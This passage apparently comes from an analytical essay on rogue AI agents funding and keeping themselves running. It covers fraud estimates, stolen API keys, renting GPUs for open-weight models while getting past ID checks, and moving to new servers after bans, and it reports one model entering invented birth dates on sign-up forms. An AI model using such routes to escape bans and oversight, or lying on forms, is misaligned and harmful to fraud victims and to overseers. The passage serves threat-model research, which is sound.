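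All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the businesses that sold anything also depended on an account with another company. On sign-up forms, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one and GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms on a business's behalf. A model that refuses to do these things would have trouble opening a replacement account, even with plenty of money.

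An agent's owner may also have a reason to help it. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps its own wallet and sends part of its surplus to its developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones. A developer who earns money from an agent would be more willing to lend it a phone number or pass an ID check for it.

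### Raising money through crime

The best-known argument that agents could fund themselves illegally is in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) by METR, the group behind the TaskRabbit test. The paper's main example is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to send a payment to the criminal's account. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

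The LessWrong reader who ran an OpenClaw agent argued instead that frontier models cost too much for scams to support many such agents. METR's figure contradicts this if agents could win that share. An agent costs $143 a day, or about $52,000 a year, so $100 million would pay for about 1,900 agents. But the estimate is based on the size of the market and does not show how an agent with no money would carry out its first successful theft. The agent would have to compete with experienced criminals, and its model might refuse to help.

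The agent would also need somewhere to receive the money. Companies normally pay suppliers by bank transfer, so it would need a bank account in someone's name, or an accomplice who had one. Either way, someone would have to pass the identity check that the agent could avoid by using cryptocurrency. Ransom payments in cryptocurrency would not have this problem, but a serious crime would attract investigators who might not pursue a mere breach of a usage policy.

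Stealing model access avoids the payment. Attackers stole an API key from METR and used it for three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. They used credits worth about $600,000 at normal prices, or $29,000 a day, enough to pay for 200 agents at the shop's rate. METR attributed the theft to outside attackers, not to agents in its tests. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR would not have noticed the theft from a growing bill.

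The ShinyHunters-linked hackers also used a stolen key for about three weeks. Two cases are too few to establish how long a stolen key typically works, especially since thefts that fail within an hour rarely make the news. But they do show that the high price of frontier models need not stop an agent that can steal a key.

### Running an open-weight model on rented hardware

An agent could avoid model providers' bans by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a rented server. METR's scenario mostly concerns agents like this, which have their own copy of a model and spend their income on hardware. The agent would give up the strongest closed models, but it might not earn much less. The Chinese company Zhipu has released most of its GLM models openly, and its GLM-5.2 finished second to Claude Opus 4.7 and ahead of GPT-5.5 in Petersson's simulated vending business.

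The hardware is expensive for a single agent. Tunguz's *The GPU Revenue Ladder* shows the rental price of a B200, a high-end Nvidia AI chip, rising from $4.40 to $8.08 an hour. One B200 has about 180 GB of memory, so the 1 TB model in eggsyntax's comparison would need at least six, which cost $1,164 a day at the higher price. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size reduces this to two chips and $388 a day, usually with some loss of quality. Both figures are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text the model is working on.

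A company that sells the same model by the token can charge far less because its chips serve many customers at once, while a lone agent leaves most of a chip's capacity unused. Renting chips therefore suits a group better than a single agent. If 20 agents shared the two chips, each would pay about $19 a day, close to the illustrative API bill, but all 20 would stop if they lost the server.

The agent could instead pay a hosting firm by the token to use an open-weight model. It would again depend on an account, but a ban would matter less than one from Anthropic, because another firm could sell it access to the same model.

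An agent that rents its own chips still needs an account with the company that owns them, and that company can ask for a card or an ID and refuse a customer it has banned. METR thought that rogue agents buying chips would probably get past basic identity checks by using shell companies. Molty21's host accepted bitcoin without a KYC check, but Molty21 was renting a server to run an agent's software. That is little evidence that an anonymous customer could rent the far more expensive chips that run a large model.

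A hosting company also has less information about how an account is used than a model provider does, because it does not normally read the data its customers' programs process. It might act only after a complaint, an unpaid bill or signs of an attack, so the agent's account could last longer.

After a ban, the agent would have to move its model as well as its small folder of text files. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading the 250 GB compressed model to a new server would take about 33 minutes and cost $9 in chip time. The full 1 TB model would take more than two hours and cost about $108. The agent's own model would be offline, but a simple script could start the download if the agent had written it and rented the second server in advance. Keeping two more chips ready would cost another $388 a day.
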